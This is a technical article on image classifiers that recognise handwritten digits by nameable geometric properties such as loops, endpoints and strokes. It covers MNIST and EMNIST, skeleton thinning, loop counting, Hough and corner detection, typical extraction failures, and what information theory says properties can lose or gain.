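# Image classifiers that recognise by strokes, loops, endpoints and other nameable geometric properties

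## What a property-based image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. A handwritten 6, for example, can be stored as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with a number for the darkness of each pixel. Most classifiers calculate the class directly from these 784 numbers. A property-based classifier first uses them to work out properties that a person would use to describe the 6, such as one loop and one endpoint (a place where a line stops) at the top. It then picks the class from those properties, so a person can compare the reason for its choice with the image.

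The short description leaves out many details, including how thick the pen was, how far the digit leans and how large the loop is relative to the stem. Only some of these details affect the class. By a strict definition, a 6 whose loop is not quite closed has no loop, though almost every reader would recognise it immediately.

### Basic terms

A *property* is an attribute of an image that a person can name and that helps to tell classes apart. A loop qualifies, because a normal 0, 6 or 9 has one, an 8 has two and a 1 has none. The grey value of the 312th pixel does not qualify, because although it may well help a computer to separate a 6 from a 7, nobody would accept it as a reason. The definition in Case Western Reserve University's *Explainable AI Architectures*, a talk on such systems, also includes the requirement that a property should be able to give the user a rationale for the decision.

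Few properties are useful for every class. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2024) note in *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Explain Recognition Results* that an ellipse does not apply to a well-formed 1. They give this as a common reason why a classifier that uses a single property recognises characters less well than one that uses the original image.

A *property transform* is a fixed procedure that turns an image into a new image or a number showing one property. One transform might count the closed loops. Another might thin the pen strokes to a skeleton, whose lines are one pixel wide and keep the strokes' connections. A *raw-input classifier* learns directly from pixel values, without a property transform. *Initialization of a Polyharmonic Cascade, Launch and Testing* (2025), a paper on a new learning method, describes an extreme case in which the program receives the 784 pixel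 values as "a bag of pixels" and does not use the fact that they form a picture.

Both kinds of classifier learn from examples. Developers fit the classifier to a *training set* of images labelled with their correct classes, then measure it on a *test set* of other labelled images that were not used in the fitting. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the procedure as letting developers do what they like with the training set, after which the classifiers are ranked by their results on the test set. *Accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier gets right, and the *error rate* is the share it gets wrong. The two figures carry the same information but can leave different impressions, since a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% looks small but doubles the number of mistakes.

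### MNIST and EMNIST

Handwritten characters are the main test bed for such properties, and most of these characters come from two collections. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of single digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it from two older collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as they explain in *The MNIST Database*. Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in one, and high-school students wrote those in the other. The employees' digits were much easier to recognise, so the three researchers mixed both sources in equal parts. They also made sure no writer appears in both the training set and the test set. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a field of 28 by 28. Pixel values run from 0 for background to 255 for full ink. At this resolution, a pen stroke is only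 a few pixels wide, and a small loop may enclose only a handful of pixels.

EMNIST adds letters. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, converted a whole NIST collection of digits and letters into the MNIST format, so that a program written for MNIST images can take the new ones as well. They published the result in several selections, for which NIST gives these sizes:

| Collection | Images | Classes |
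|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 10 (digits) |
| EMNIST ByClass | 814,255 | 62 (digits, capitals, small letters) |
| EMNIST ByMerge | 814,255 | 47 (look-alike capitals and small letters merged) |
| EMNIST Balanced | 131,600 | 47 (as ByMerge, with equal numbers per class) |
| EMNIST Letters | 145,600 | 26 (every capital merged with its small letter) |
| EMNIST Digits | 280,000 | 10 (digits) |

Letters are harder than digits to tell apart by nameable properties. The selection reduces 62 classes to 47 by merging the capital and small forms of 15 letters, including C, O and S, because they look so alike. It still keeps the digit 0 and the letter O as separate classes, although "one loop, no endpoints" describes both.

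There is little room left for improvement on MNIST itself. The table of results that LeCun and colleagues kept starts at an error rate of 12.0% for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, and goes down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks, which are neural networks that scan the image with small learned filters. An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, found that single ordinary convolutional networks reach about 99.7% accuracy and that their best combination reaches 99.91%, or nine mistakes in 10,000 images.

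At that level, the reliability of the test labels limits what the score can measure. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) showed 100 suspicious MNIST test images to five reviewers each. For 15 of the images, fewer than three reviewers agreed with the official label. A classifier that makes only nine mistakes must therefore match at least six of those 15 labels.

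MNIST is no longer useful for measuring progress in recognition, but researchers keep it for other purposes. In 2017, Cohen and colleagues described it as more a means of testing a system than a challenge. *BHDD* (2026), a paper on Burmese handwritten digits, still lists MNIST as the most common benchmark for digit recognition and notes that its fixed format made results easy to compare across models.

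A study of properties needs to compare classifiers, and MNIST is precise enough for that. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, calculate that an error rate near 1% on the usual test set has an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images. Testing two classifiers on the same images can reveal much smaller differences, sometimes as few as four extra mistakes in 10,000, because only the images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never distributed. A standard convolutional network had an error rate of 1.08% on these, against 0.82% on the usual test set, but the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same. A gap of one percentage point between a property-based classifier and a pixel-based one amounts to 100 images on the usual test set, far more than chance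 would produce, although both measured error rates are probably a little too low.

### By construction and post hoc

A classifier is *explainable by construction* when it must base its decision on nameable quantities. *Explanation based Handwriting Verification* (2019) describes one for a forensic task, deciding whether the same person wrote two samples of the word "and". A neural network first estimates 15 expert-named handwriting features for each sample, and the program then compares the samples feature by feature. Someone who doubts the verdict can check which features matched and which differed.

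A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's decision, produced after the decision for a model that was not designed to provide one. For images it is often a heat map, a copy of the image in which colour marks the pixels that most influenced the decision. Pundy (2023), in *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks*, examined such maps for networks that identify the writer of a text. The pixel-by-pixel maps highlighted similar parts of a letter wherever it occurred, which resembles how forensic experts work, and Pundy judged them suitable for assisting those experts. Maps tied to single points had misleading highlights, and Pundy judged them unsuitable.

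A heat map shows where in an image the model found its evidence, but not what that evidence was. Colour on the upper half of a 9 could equally mean that the model detected a loop or that it detected a lot of ink. This is Whitten and colleagues' main objection to highlighting methods, which they think do not explain a decision in plain terms.

Post hoc explanations can use named properties too. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) extracted rules from a trained MNIST network of the form "if these neurons exceed these values, the digit contains a circle". On test images, the circle rule was right 99% of the time when it applied, but it picked out only 30% of the digits that had a circle. The rules in the study were also long, with 23 conditions on average. The network still classified the digits that the circle rule missed, but the rule could not help explain those decisions.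 A classifier that is explainable by construction avoids this gap because every decision it makes uses the named quantities. It can still go wrong if those quantities do not mean what their names suggest.

### The three parts of the pipeline

Every property-based classifier has a part that extracts the properties, a part that classifies the image from them and a part that writes the explanation. For an image of a 6, the first part finds one loop low in the image and one endpoint above it. The second part then assigns a class. It may use a rule that a person could apply by hand (a loop with an endpoint above it is a 6, and a loop with an endpoint below it is a 9) or a formula learned from the training set. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the types of model that researchers generally recognise as understandable. A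 decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is there a loop?", that ends in a class.

The wording part turns the properties behind the decision into a sentence. For instance, Whitten and colleagues' program reports that it interprets a character as an S "due to the stroke, corner, endpoint, and line properties".

Mistakes can occur in extraction, classification or the wording of the explanation. If a blot of ink closes a gap, extraction records a loop that the writer never drew, and even perfect rules will then give the wrong digit. If extraction is correct but two classes share the same properties, as 0 and O do, classification cannot tell them apart. The wording can also misrepresent a correct decision by mentioning a property that had little effect on it.

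Dividing the classifier into parts sometimes lets a person correct one part's output before the next part uses it. *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016) describes a medical test in which a patient draws a clock with a digital pen. Software sorts the pen strokes into clock face, hands and digits. A human scorer can drag a wrongly sorted stroke to its proper place, and the program then computes properties from the corrected strokes. A raw-input classifier has no comparable step at which a person could make a correction.

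### Numbers and transformed images

The extraction step can output a property as a number, such as a count of two endpoints, or as a transformed image, such as a copy of the digit with only the endpoints drawn. The choice affects how much of the classifier's decision a person can follow.

Numbers are easier to check. The clock-drawing system computes many features, including the number of strokes and the total length of ink. Its developers also picked out a subset of especially simple features that they expected clinicians to be able to verify easily, such as whether a given numeral is present on the clock face.

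*Handwritten Digit Recognition with Flood Simulation and Topological Feature Extraction* (Brociek, Pleszczyński and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 784 pixel values of a digit image with between 31 and 55 numbers. Its program simulates water running in from each of the four sides of the image and records how much of each strip of the image floods. It also records the area inside closed loops, the perimeter of the digit and the density of ink. With seven strips this makes 43 numbers, and the program picks the class by a vote among the most similar training examples. A person can state what each number means, but few people could look at a 2 and confirm that water from the left covers 13% of the second strip. A list of 43 such values is therefore a weaker explanation than "one loop, one endpoint".

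A transformed image, such as a drawing of only the endpoints, keeps more information than a count because it also shows where the endpoints lie. It still has to be interpreted, and the system of Whitten and colleagues uses learned models to do this. Each transformed image has its own classifier, which is either a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units or a support vector machine, a method that learns boundaries between classes. The classifiers then vote on the class.

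Whitten and colleagues call these same types of model an opaque box when they work on the original image. If the endpoint classifier votes for S, a person can be sure that the vote rests only on the endpoint drawing, but not whether the number of endpoints, their height or the distance between them decided it.

Concept bottleneck models are neural networks that first predict named concepts and then predict the class from those concepts. The difficulty is in the first step, because a learned network produces the numbers that represent the concepts.

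### Two questions for the evidence

How much accuracy a classifier loses by using properties instead of raw pixels depends heavily on the comparison. A fair test changes only the input. On MNIST, the 43 numbers of Brociek and colleagues gave an accuracy of 95.9%, while a similar nearest-neighbour method on the raw pixels reached up to 97.3%. The difference is 1.4 percentage points, or about half as many mistakes again. The same classifier is four points behind the 99.91% of An and colleagues, but most of that gap is due to their stronger learning method.

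Accuracy figures don't show whether an explanation is worth its drawbacks, because any benefit would be to the people who receive it, who might notice more of the program's mistakes or rely on the program more sensibly. Digits are convenient for studying how explanations work, but they are a poor test of how useful explanations are. People recognise essentially every digit in MNIST, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes, so they hardly need a program to explain its answer. An explanation becomes valuable when the user cannot see the answer at a glance, but the user may then also find it harder to judge whether the explanation is a good one.

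## How strokes, loops and endpoints are computed from pixels

A description such as "one loop, one endpoint" comes from a few fixed procedures. A program first classifies each pixel as ink or background. It then thins the ink to a skeleton, counts the skeleton's ends and branches, and counts the regions of background that the ink encloses. Separate procedures search for straight lines, circles and corners. People choose the rules and thresholds in advance, without training examples, so a person can repeat each step by hand on a small image.

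### From grey values to ink

*Binarising* an image means replacing each grey value with 1 for ink or 0 for background, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. For MNIST images, an obvious threshold is 128, about half of full ink. Pen strokes usually have a dark core and grey edges. A low threshold turns the edges into ink, which thickens the stroke and may close a small loop, while a high threshold removes them, which may break a faint stroke.

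Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *Morpho-MNIST*, a toolkit for measuring the shapes of MNIST digits. They consider 28 by 28 pixels too coarse to measure strokes accurately, so their program first enlarges each image, for example to 112 by 112 pixels. It then separates strokes from background with a threshold at half of the image's own intensity range, so that thin or faint digits are not lost. *LeapFactual* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers with altered images, uses the toolkit to measure the thickness, length and slant of digits.

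*Incremental Sequence Learning* (de Jong, 2016), which converts the MNIST digits into sequences of pen movements, adapts the threshold more closely to each image. The program raises the threshold in steps from zero and stops just before the number of connected pieces changes or fewer than half of the original ink pixels remain, or at 250 at the latest. This prevents a stroke from breaking in two, but it doesn't protect loops, because a ring with one cut is still a single piece.

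### Thinning to a skeleton

*Thinning* produces the skeleton by stripping ink from the edges of the strokes. Zhang and Suen published a standard method in 1984. It is still the default for two-dimensional images in *skeletonize*, the thinning function of the Python library scikit-image.

The method looks at one ink pixel, P1, and its eight neighbours. The neighbours are P2 to P9, clockwise from the pixel directly above, and each has the value 1 for ink or 0 for background. B is the number of ink neighbours. A is the number of times the value goes from 0 to 1 on one trip round the ring. Lü and Wang (1986), in *A Comment on "A Fast Parallel Algorithm for Thinning Digital Patterns"*, restate the rules. In its first pass, the program deletes P1 if all of these conditions hold:

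- 2 ≤ B ≤ 6. The tip of a stroke has only one ink neighbour, so it stays. A pixel deep inside the ink has seven or eight, so it stays too.
- A = 1. The ink neighbours form a single unbroken run, so they remain connected to each other without P1.
- P2 × P4 × P6 = 0. At least one of the pixels above, to the right and below is background.
- P4 × P6 × P8 = 0. At least one of the pixels to the right, below and to the left is background.

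The second pass replaces the last two conditions with P2 × P4 × P8 = 0 and P2 × P6 × P8 = 0. As a result, the first pass removes pixels from right and lower edges and from upper-left corners, while the second removes them from left and upper edges and from lower-right corners. Each pass makes all its deletions at once, and the program repeats the two passes until nothing changes.

A stroke two pixels wide shows most clearly why there are two passes. Every pixel in it lies on an edge, so a single pass that worked on both sides would delete the whole stroke.

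### A 6 worked by hand

The drawing below shows a small 6 before and after thinning. The sign # stands for ink, a dot for background and x for a pixel that the method deletes.

```
        before thinning      after thinning
column  1 2 3 4 5 6 7        1 2 3 4 5 6 7
row 1   . . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
row 2   . # # . . . .        . x x . . . .
row 3   . # # . . . .        . # x . . . .
row 4   . # # . . . .        . # x . . . .
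row 5   . # # # # # .        . # # # # # .
row 6   . # # . . # .        . # x . . # .
row 7   . # # . . # .        . # x . . # .
row 8   . # # # # # .        . x # # # # .
row 9   . . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

All seven deletions happen in the first pass. The pixel in row 3, column 3 has five ink neighbours in a single run, and the pixel to its right is background, so the program deletes it. The pixel in row 3, column 2 also has five in a single run, but the pixels above it, to its right and below it are all ink, so it stays. By the second pass it has only one ink neighbour, which makes it a tip, and the condition on B prevents its deletion. No other pixel meets the conditions in that pass, so 15 of the 22 ink pixels remain as the skeleton.

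The *crossing number* then sorts the skeleton's pixels into endpoints, ordinary points and junctions, where branches meet:

CN = ½ Σ |p(i) − p(i+1)|

Here p(1) to p(8) are the values of the eight neighbours in order round the ring, and p(9) is p(1) again. The sum counts every change between ink and background. Each branch that leaves the pixel causes two changes, so half the sum is the number of branches. The three kinds of pixel all occur in the 6:

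| Pixel | Neighbours, clockwise from above | Changes | CN | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 | 1 | endpoint |
| Row 5, column 4 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 4 | 2 | ordinary point |
| Row 5, column 2 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 6 | 3 | junction |

The other 12 pixels have a crossing number of 2. The 6 therefore has one endpoint, at the top of the stem, and one junction, where the stem meets the loop.

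Castro and colleagues find the tips and forks of strokes with what looks like an easier test, counting each pixel's ink neighbours. This test would give wrong results on this skeleton, because eight of the 15 pixels have three or more ink neighbours, mostly beside corners and around the one real junction. MiToBo's *SkeletonAnalysisHelper*, a software component that counts neighbours, therefore requires a stricter skeleton in which every ordinary point has exactly two neighbours. The number of junctions in an explanation can thus depend on the thinning method used.

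### Loops

A loop encloses a region of background, so a program can find it by *flood fill*. The program starts at a background pixel in the corner of the image and marks every background pixel it can reach without crossing ink. Any background left unmarked lies inside a loop. In the original 6, four background pixels remain unmarked, in rows 6 and 7 and columns 4 and 5. They form one connected region, so the 6 has one loop.

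The fill must not move diagonally. On the skeleton of the 6, the ink pixels in row 7, column 2 and row 8, column 3 touch only at a corner. A fill that could move diagonally would pass between them into the loop, and the loop would go undetected. *Topological Numbers* (Lohou, 2024) gives the general rule: if diagonal contact connects ink, it must not connect background, and vice versa. This rule is what guarantees that a closed curve separates an inside from an outside, as it does on paper.

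The *Euler number* is a quicker way to count loops. It is the number of connected pieces of ink minus the number of holes. The documentation for Octave's *bweuler* function, which calculates it, gives the example of a figure shaped like an 8, which has one piece and two holes and so an Euler number of −1. The 6 has one piece and one hole, so its Euler number is 0.

A program can compute the Euler number without finding any pieces or holes. The method in *A novel bit-quad-based Euler number computing algorithm* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2015) slides a two-by-two-pixel window across the image and counts two patterns. The first has ink at the lower right and background in the other three places. The second has background at the upper left and ink at the upper right and lower left. The Euler number is the first count minus the second. On the skeleton of the 6, the first pattern occurs once, at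 the tip of the stem, and the second occurs once, at the lower right of the loop, so the Euler number is 1 − 1 = 0.

Yao and colleagues also mention an older method that computes the Euler number from the skeleton's endpoints and three-way junctions. If every junction has three branches, and every piece of ink has at least one endpoint or junction or is a simple ring, the Euler number is the number of endpoints minus the number of junctions, divided by two. For the 6 this is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. The formula is a useful check because if its result disagrees with the flood fill, one of the counts is wrong.

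The Euler number gives the number of loops only if the number of pieces is known. A speck of ink beside the 6 would raise the image's Euler number to 1, the same as for a single stroke without a loop.

### Lines and circles

The *Hough transform* finds straight lines by voting. Duda and Hart (1972), in *Use of the Hough Transformation To Detect Lines and Curves in Pictures*, gave it its usual form, which describes a line by two numbers:

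ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ

Here ρ is the line's distance from the origin, with a sign showing which side of the origin the line is on, and θ is the direction in which that distance is measured. Many lines pass through each ink pixel (x, y), one for each θ. For each pixel, the program goes through a fixed list of angles, calculates ρ for each angle and adds a vote to the table cell for that ρ and θ. Votes from pixels on the same line go to the same cell, so a cell with many votes indicates a line.

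With x as the column and y as the row, the stem and left side of the thinned 6 give five votes to θ = 0°, ρ = 2. The top of the loop gives five votes to θ = 90°, ρ = 5. The computation this method needs grows in proportion to the number of ink pixels, whereas the computation needed to test a line through every pair of pixels grows with the square of that number.

Pixels don't have to touch to vote for the same line. In the 6, the tip of the stem, the middle of the loop's top edge and the pixel in row 7, column 6 lie on one diagonal, which gets three votes although no stroke runs along it. Duda and Hart had the same problem with a picture of a box. With a threshold of 35 votes, their program found nine real lines but missed two edges on the top of the box. Lowering the threshold to 24 would have found one of these edges but also produced a false line.

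A circle needs three numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius, so the table of votes becomes three-dimensional. A tilted ellipse needs five, and Duda and Hart warn that the work grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A handwritten 0 is also rarely an exact circle, and the votes for a lopsided loop spread over many neighbouring cells. A threshold high enough to exclude chance alignments may therefore exclude the loop too.

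Lines and circles remain attractive as features because they are easy to name. In *A Nonsynaptic Memory Based Neural Network for Hand-Written Digit Classification*, Faghihi, Cai and colleagues (2022) described digits by lines in several directions and by full or half circles, which they stored in ten artificial neurons. Their classifier reached 86% accuracy on MNIST, while ordinary classifiers reach 97% or more. Their unusual learning method may account for part of the gap.

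### Corners and the convex hull

A corner detector can work directly on grey values. Harris and Stephens (1988), in *A Combined Corner and Edge Detector*, start by considering how the view through a small window on the image changes when the window shifts slightly. On a flat area, no shift changes the view much. On an edge, a shift along the edge changes the view little, but a shift across it changes the view a lot. At a corner, every shift changes the view.

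To calculate this, the program measures how fast the brightness changes horizontally (X) and vertically (Y) at each pixel. It adds up X², Y² and XY over the window, with more weight near the centre, to get three numbers A, B and C. These form a matrix M with A and B on its diagonal and C in the other two places. The corner response is

R = Det(M) − k · Tr(M)² = (AB − C²) − k (A + B)²

where k is a small constant. With k = 0.05, a vertical edge with A = 1 and B = C = 0 gives R = −0.05. A corner with A = B = 1 and C = 0 gives R = 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8. A flat area gives a value near zero. The program marks a corner where R is positive and larger than at the surrounding pixels.

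Harris and Stephens designed the detector for tracking points in outdoor film scenes. In handwriting, it can also count an isolated dot as a corner, because shifting the view in any direction changes what it contains. Halving the contrast divides A, B and C by four and the response R by sixteen, so with a fixed threshold the program may find a corner in a dark 7 but miss it in a faint 7 of the same shape.

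The *convex hull* of a digit is the smallest shape without dents that contains all of its ink, like a rubber band stretched round it. Filling the hull of the unthinned 6 adds seven pixels, four inside the loop and three in the notch to the right of the stem. The talk from Case Western Reserve University lists both flood fill and the convex hull as transforms for the property "enclosed region". The two can give different results, because the hull also fills the open side of a C, which strictly encloses nothing. A small gap in a loop hardly affects the hull.

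### How extraction fails

Suppose the pen skips, leaving a one-pixel gap at row 7, column 6 in the original image of the 6. The flood fill now reaches the inside of the loop, and the Euler number rises from 0 to 1. After thinning, the skeleton has three endpoints, one junction and no loop, which also describes a capital E, F, T or Y. Thickening the ink by one pixel before thinning would close the gap but also fill all four pixels inside the loop.

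Castro and colleagues tested the effect of such damage on four ordinary raw-input classifiers. They trained them on intact MNIST digits, then tested them on a mixture of intact digits, digits with three small breaks and digits with a local swelling. People can still easily recognise the damaged digits. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points for a nearest-neighbour method, 4.9 for a support vector machine, 5.4 for a convolutional network and 7.2 for a plain neural network. Castro and colleagues suggest that the nearest-neighbour method lost the least accuracy because the damage alters only a few pixels, which barely changes the distance between images. By contrast, one break in the right place changes a loop count from one to zero.

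Thinning can turn a speck on the edge of a stroke into a short false branch, or **spur**. If the 6 has an extra ink pixel in row 4, column 7, touching the loop only at a corner, that pixel has one ink neighbour, so the method keeps it as if it were the tip of a stroke. The skeleton then has two endpoints and two junctions, but the Euler number is still 0 and so doesn't reveal the spur. Lü and Wang describe a similar case in which thinning made a tiny speck on a letter H more prominent.

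Programs usually remove spurs afterwards by deleting short branches. Davies and Celano (1993), in *Analysis of skeleton junctions in 3\*3 windows*, use the crossing number to do this. The length limit is hard to choose, because one that removes every spur may also remove the small flag at the top of a 1. *A Hybrid Line Thinning Approach*, which deals with maps, also reconnects broken lines after thinning and extends tips that have worn away. The stem of the 6 above lost its top row this way.

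Zhang and Suen's thinning method can erase strokes, although they reported that it preserves endpoints and connections. Lü and Wang found that it shrinks a diagonal stroke two pixels thick to one or two points. It also deletes any shape that thinning reduces to a square of two by two pixels, because all four pixels meet the conditions for deletion at the same time. The dot of a small i could vanish this way. Raising the lower limit on B, the number of neighbouring pixels that belong to the stroke, from 2 to 3 saves the diagonal strokes but not the square.

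Deleting pixels simultaneously is a general source of such errors, because two pixels may each be safe to remove alone but not together. In *Note on fifteen 2D parallel thinning algorithms*, Couprie checked fifteen methods by computer. He proved that ten always preserve an image's pieces and holes, and found counterexamples for the other five. He did not include methods that work in directional passes, such as Zhang and Suen's. A program that needs reliable loop counts can therefore use a method proven to preserve holes, or count the loops before thinning.

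Even a thinning method proven to preserve topology needs a definition of an endpoint. *Sufficient Conditions for Topology Preservation*, by Németh, Kardos and Palágyi, presents methods based on five different definitions. All the methods preserve pieces and holes, but the definition determines which small projections survive as branches.

A broad stroke can fill a small loop completely, and no later step can recover it. Castro and colleagues point out that stroke thickness in MNIST depends not just on the pen but also on scaling, because the makers of the collection scaled the original images by different factors. Two digits written with the same pen may differ in thickness, and one may keep its loop while the other loses it. De Jong thinned the whole collection and found that the skeleton keeps the shape of many digits but loses relevant information in others.

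People write the same digit with different parts, so digits can be hard to tell apart even when the program extracts every part correctly. A 4 has a loop only if its top is closed. A plain 7 has two endpoints and no junction, but a 7 with a bar through its stem has four endpoints and a crossing, as does an open 4. A rule for 4 therefore needs at least two versions, one of which also matches a barred 7. To separate the two digits, the program needs measurements such as the position of the crossing or the direction of the strokes, which make the explanation longer.

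### Recognisers built from strokes and graphs

Researchers were building digit recognisers from geometric parts well before anyone presented such parts as a way to explain decisions. In 1988 Lam and Suen described a system that broke a digit into simple parts and classified it by their arrangement. A slower, more flexible matching procedure handled the digits that a fast structural classifier could not. The system made very few errors, but it was slow because each image needed extensive preparation and the matching was complex.

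*Handprinted Digit Recognition by Stroke Tracing*, from the University of Calgary, describes a method that divides strokes into line segments. It starts where the pen first touches the paper and follows the segments as long as their direction and length match a stored template. Its error rate was 3.3%.

*Recognition of Handwritten Digits using Structural Information* (Behnke, Pfister and Rojas, 1997) gives the most detailed account of a graph-based system. The program smooths the image without binarising the strokes, then keeps a pixel for the skeleton if fewer than three of its neighbours are at least as dark. It joins the skeleton pixels into lines, removes short branches and merges neighbouring junctions into crossings. The resulting graph records the digit's curves and the ends, junctions and crossings where they meet.

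Handwriting varies so much that the training digits produced about 500 different graphs, of which about 300 were common enough to use as prototypes. Some graphs almost determined the digit, such as a single loop for a 0 or two loops touching at a crossing for an 8. Others were ambiguous. Fours shared a graph with sevens, and nines shared graphs with both fives and sixes. For each prototype, Behnke and colleagues trained a separate small classifier to choose among the digits that the graph left possible. Each classifier used between 19 and 128 measurements, such as the lengths and positions of the curves.

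The system could also reject a digit as unreadable. When set to reject as many digits as it misread, it correctly recognised 96.8% of a final set of NIST digits. On digits from German postcodes it reached 95.3%, against 95% to 96% for neural networks that worked directly on the pixels. Combining it with one of these networks raised the figure to 97.8%. Of the digits that this network rejected, the graph-based system classified about 70% correctly and 8% wrongly, and rejected the rest. Behnke and colleagues concluded that the two approaches were largely independent, so structural information could improve a classifier that already used the pixels.

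## What theory says properties can lose and gain

Behnke and colleagues improved on a neural network by adding stroke graphs, which their program had built from images of the same digits. According to information theory, the graphs could not contain any information about the digit that was missing from the full image, so the network must have left some of the image's information unused. A real program, with limited training images and a limited model, may therefore learn less from a property than the property could reveal about the class.

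### Why no property adds information

Let X be an image, Y its class and t(X) a property that a program computes from the image. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *data-processing inequality* is

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

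Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that no function can turn an image's raw pixels into features that have more mutual information with the label than the pixels have.

Converting images to properties also cannot lower the *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible classification rule. For example, counting the loops in an image of a digit and then applying the best rule for naming digits from loop counts is itself a way to name the digit from the image, so the best rule for images must be at least as accurate. The same argument applies to any other property computed from the image.

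Turning every image upside down loses no information, because a program can turn it back. Thinning discards the thickness of the strokes, which matters little to the class, while a loop count discards almost everything in the image. Keeping the pixels and adding a property computed from them leaves the mutual information with the class unchanged. The data processing inequality doesn't cover information from other sources, such as the stroke order recorded by a digital pen, which the finished drawing may not show.

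### A calculation with ten ideal digits

Suppose the ten digits are equally likely, everyone writes each digit the same way, with an open 4 and a plain 7, and the program extracts every property correctly. Identifying a digit then takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information.

The loop count sorts the digits into three groups. Six digits have no loop, the 0, 6 and 9 have one, and the 8 has two. A program given only the loop count can do no better than always guess the same digit from each group. A group of n digits comes up n/10 of the time, and the guess is then right 1/n of the time. Each group therefore adds 1/10 to the accuracy, whatever its size, so three groups give 3/10.

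Learning that a digit belongs to a group of n yields log₂(10/n) bits. The average over all groups is

I = Σ (n/10) · log₂(10/n)

For the loop count this is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.30 bits. More properties split the groups further:

| Properties known | Digits that share the same values | Best accuracy | Information, of 3.32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | {1,2,3,4,5,7} {0,6,9} {8} | 3/10 | 1.30 |
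| Loops and endpoints | {1,2,3,5,7} {4} {0} {6,9} {8} | 5/10 | 1.96 |
| Loops, endpoints and whether an endpoint is high or low | {1,2,3,5,7} {4} {0} {6} {9} {8} | 6/10 | 2.16 |

The endpoint count singles out the open 4, which has four endpoints, and the 0, which has none. Endpoint height separates the 6, whose endpoint is at the top, from the 9, whose endpoint is at the bottom. It doesn't separate 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, which each have one end near the top and one near the bottom. To go further, the program would have to distinguish left from right. A 2 has its upper end on the left and its lower end on the right, and a 5 has the reverse.

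The best accuracy depends only on the number of groups, but the information also depends on their sizes. A property that splits the digits into two sets of five gives 1 bit, and one that picks out only the 8 gives 0.47 bits. Either property alone allows an accuracy of at most 2/10. Separating all ten digits takes at least four yes-or-no properties, since three can form no more than eight groups.

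A new property may also add no information. If a skeleton is in one piece and has only three-way junctions, its endpoint and loop counts determine its number of junctions, by the formula that links the Euler number to endpoints and junctions. Including the junction count would make the explanation longer but no more informative.

People write digits differently, and if half of them closed the top of their 4s, the loop count would still allow an accuracy of 3/10, but the information it gives about the digit would fall to 1.24 bits. Adcock, Carlsson and Carlsson (2013), in *The Ring of Algebraic Functions on Persistence Bar Codes*, note that three of the ten digits have loops in some people's handwriting and not in others'. They conclude that loop counts alone cannot tell the digits apart, so they also use position. Their program sweeps across the binarised image from each of the four sides,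 adding ink as it goes, and records where pieces and loops appear and disappear. In a sweep from the top, the loop of a 9 appears earlier than the loop of a 6.

Adcock and colleagues condensed these records into 32 numbers per digit. Using those numbers, a support vector machine recognised about 92% of MNIST digits, compared with the 6/10 in the table. The extra information makes the properties harder to name. One of the numbers, for example, is found by multiplying the position where each loop appears by the distance until it disappears, then adding up the results. The program most often confused 5s with 2s written without a loop, and it also often confused 7s with slanted 3s. Both pairs come from the group of digits that the ideal calculation does not separate.

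### What a limited program can use

The data-processing inequality does not account for computing effort. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an RSA-encrypted message. Unlimited computation could in principle recover the text, so the encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, even though the plain text is far more useful to any real reader.

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of models that the program is able to use. A model f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each class y. It can also answer without any input, written ∅. The definitions are

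H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[x](y) that any model f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The penalty −log f[x](y) is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. *Usable information*, I_V, is how much the input reduces the smallest penalty that models in V can achieve. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, and no property can increase it. With a smaller family, a property can have more usable information than the image it came from. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the property makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

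The crossing number, for example, is a sum of terms |p(i) − p(i+1)|, each of which is 1 if two neighbouring pixels differ. In the simplest case there are two pixels, each independently equally likely to be ink or background, and the class is whether they differ. The pixels determine the class, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the family is logistic regression, the model adds up weighted pixel values and converts the sum into a probability. Ink in the first pixel means "different" if the second is background but "same" if the second is ink, and a fixed weight cannot represent both. The best such model predicts 50% every time, so the usable information is 0. If the program supplies |p(1) − p(2)| as the input instead, the same kind of model can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit.

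A neural network with a hidden layer can work out the difference itself, so the property adds nothing to a family of such networks here. Properties should therefore help simple models more than powerful ones.

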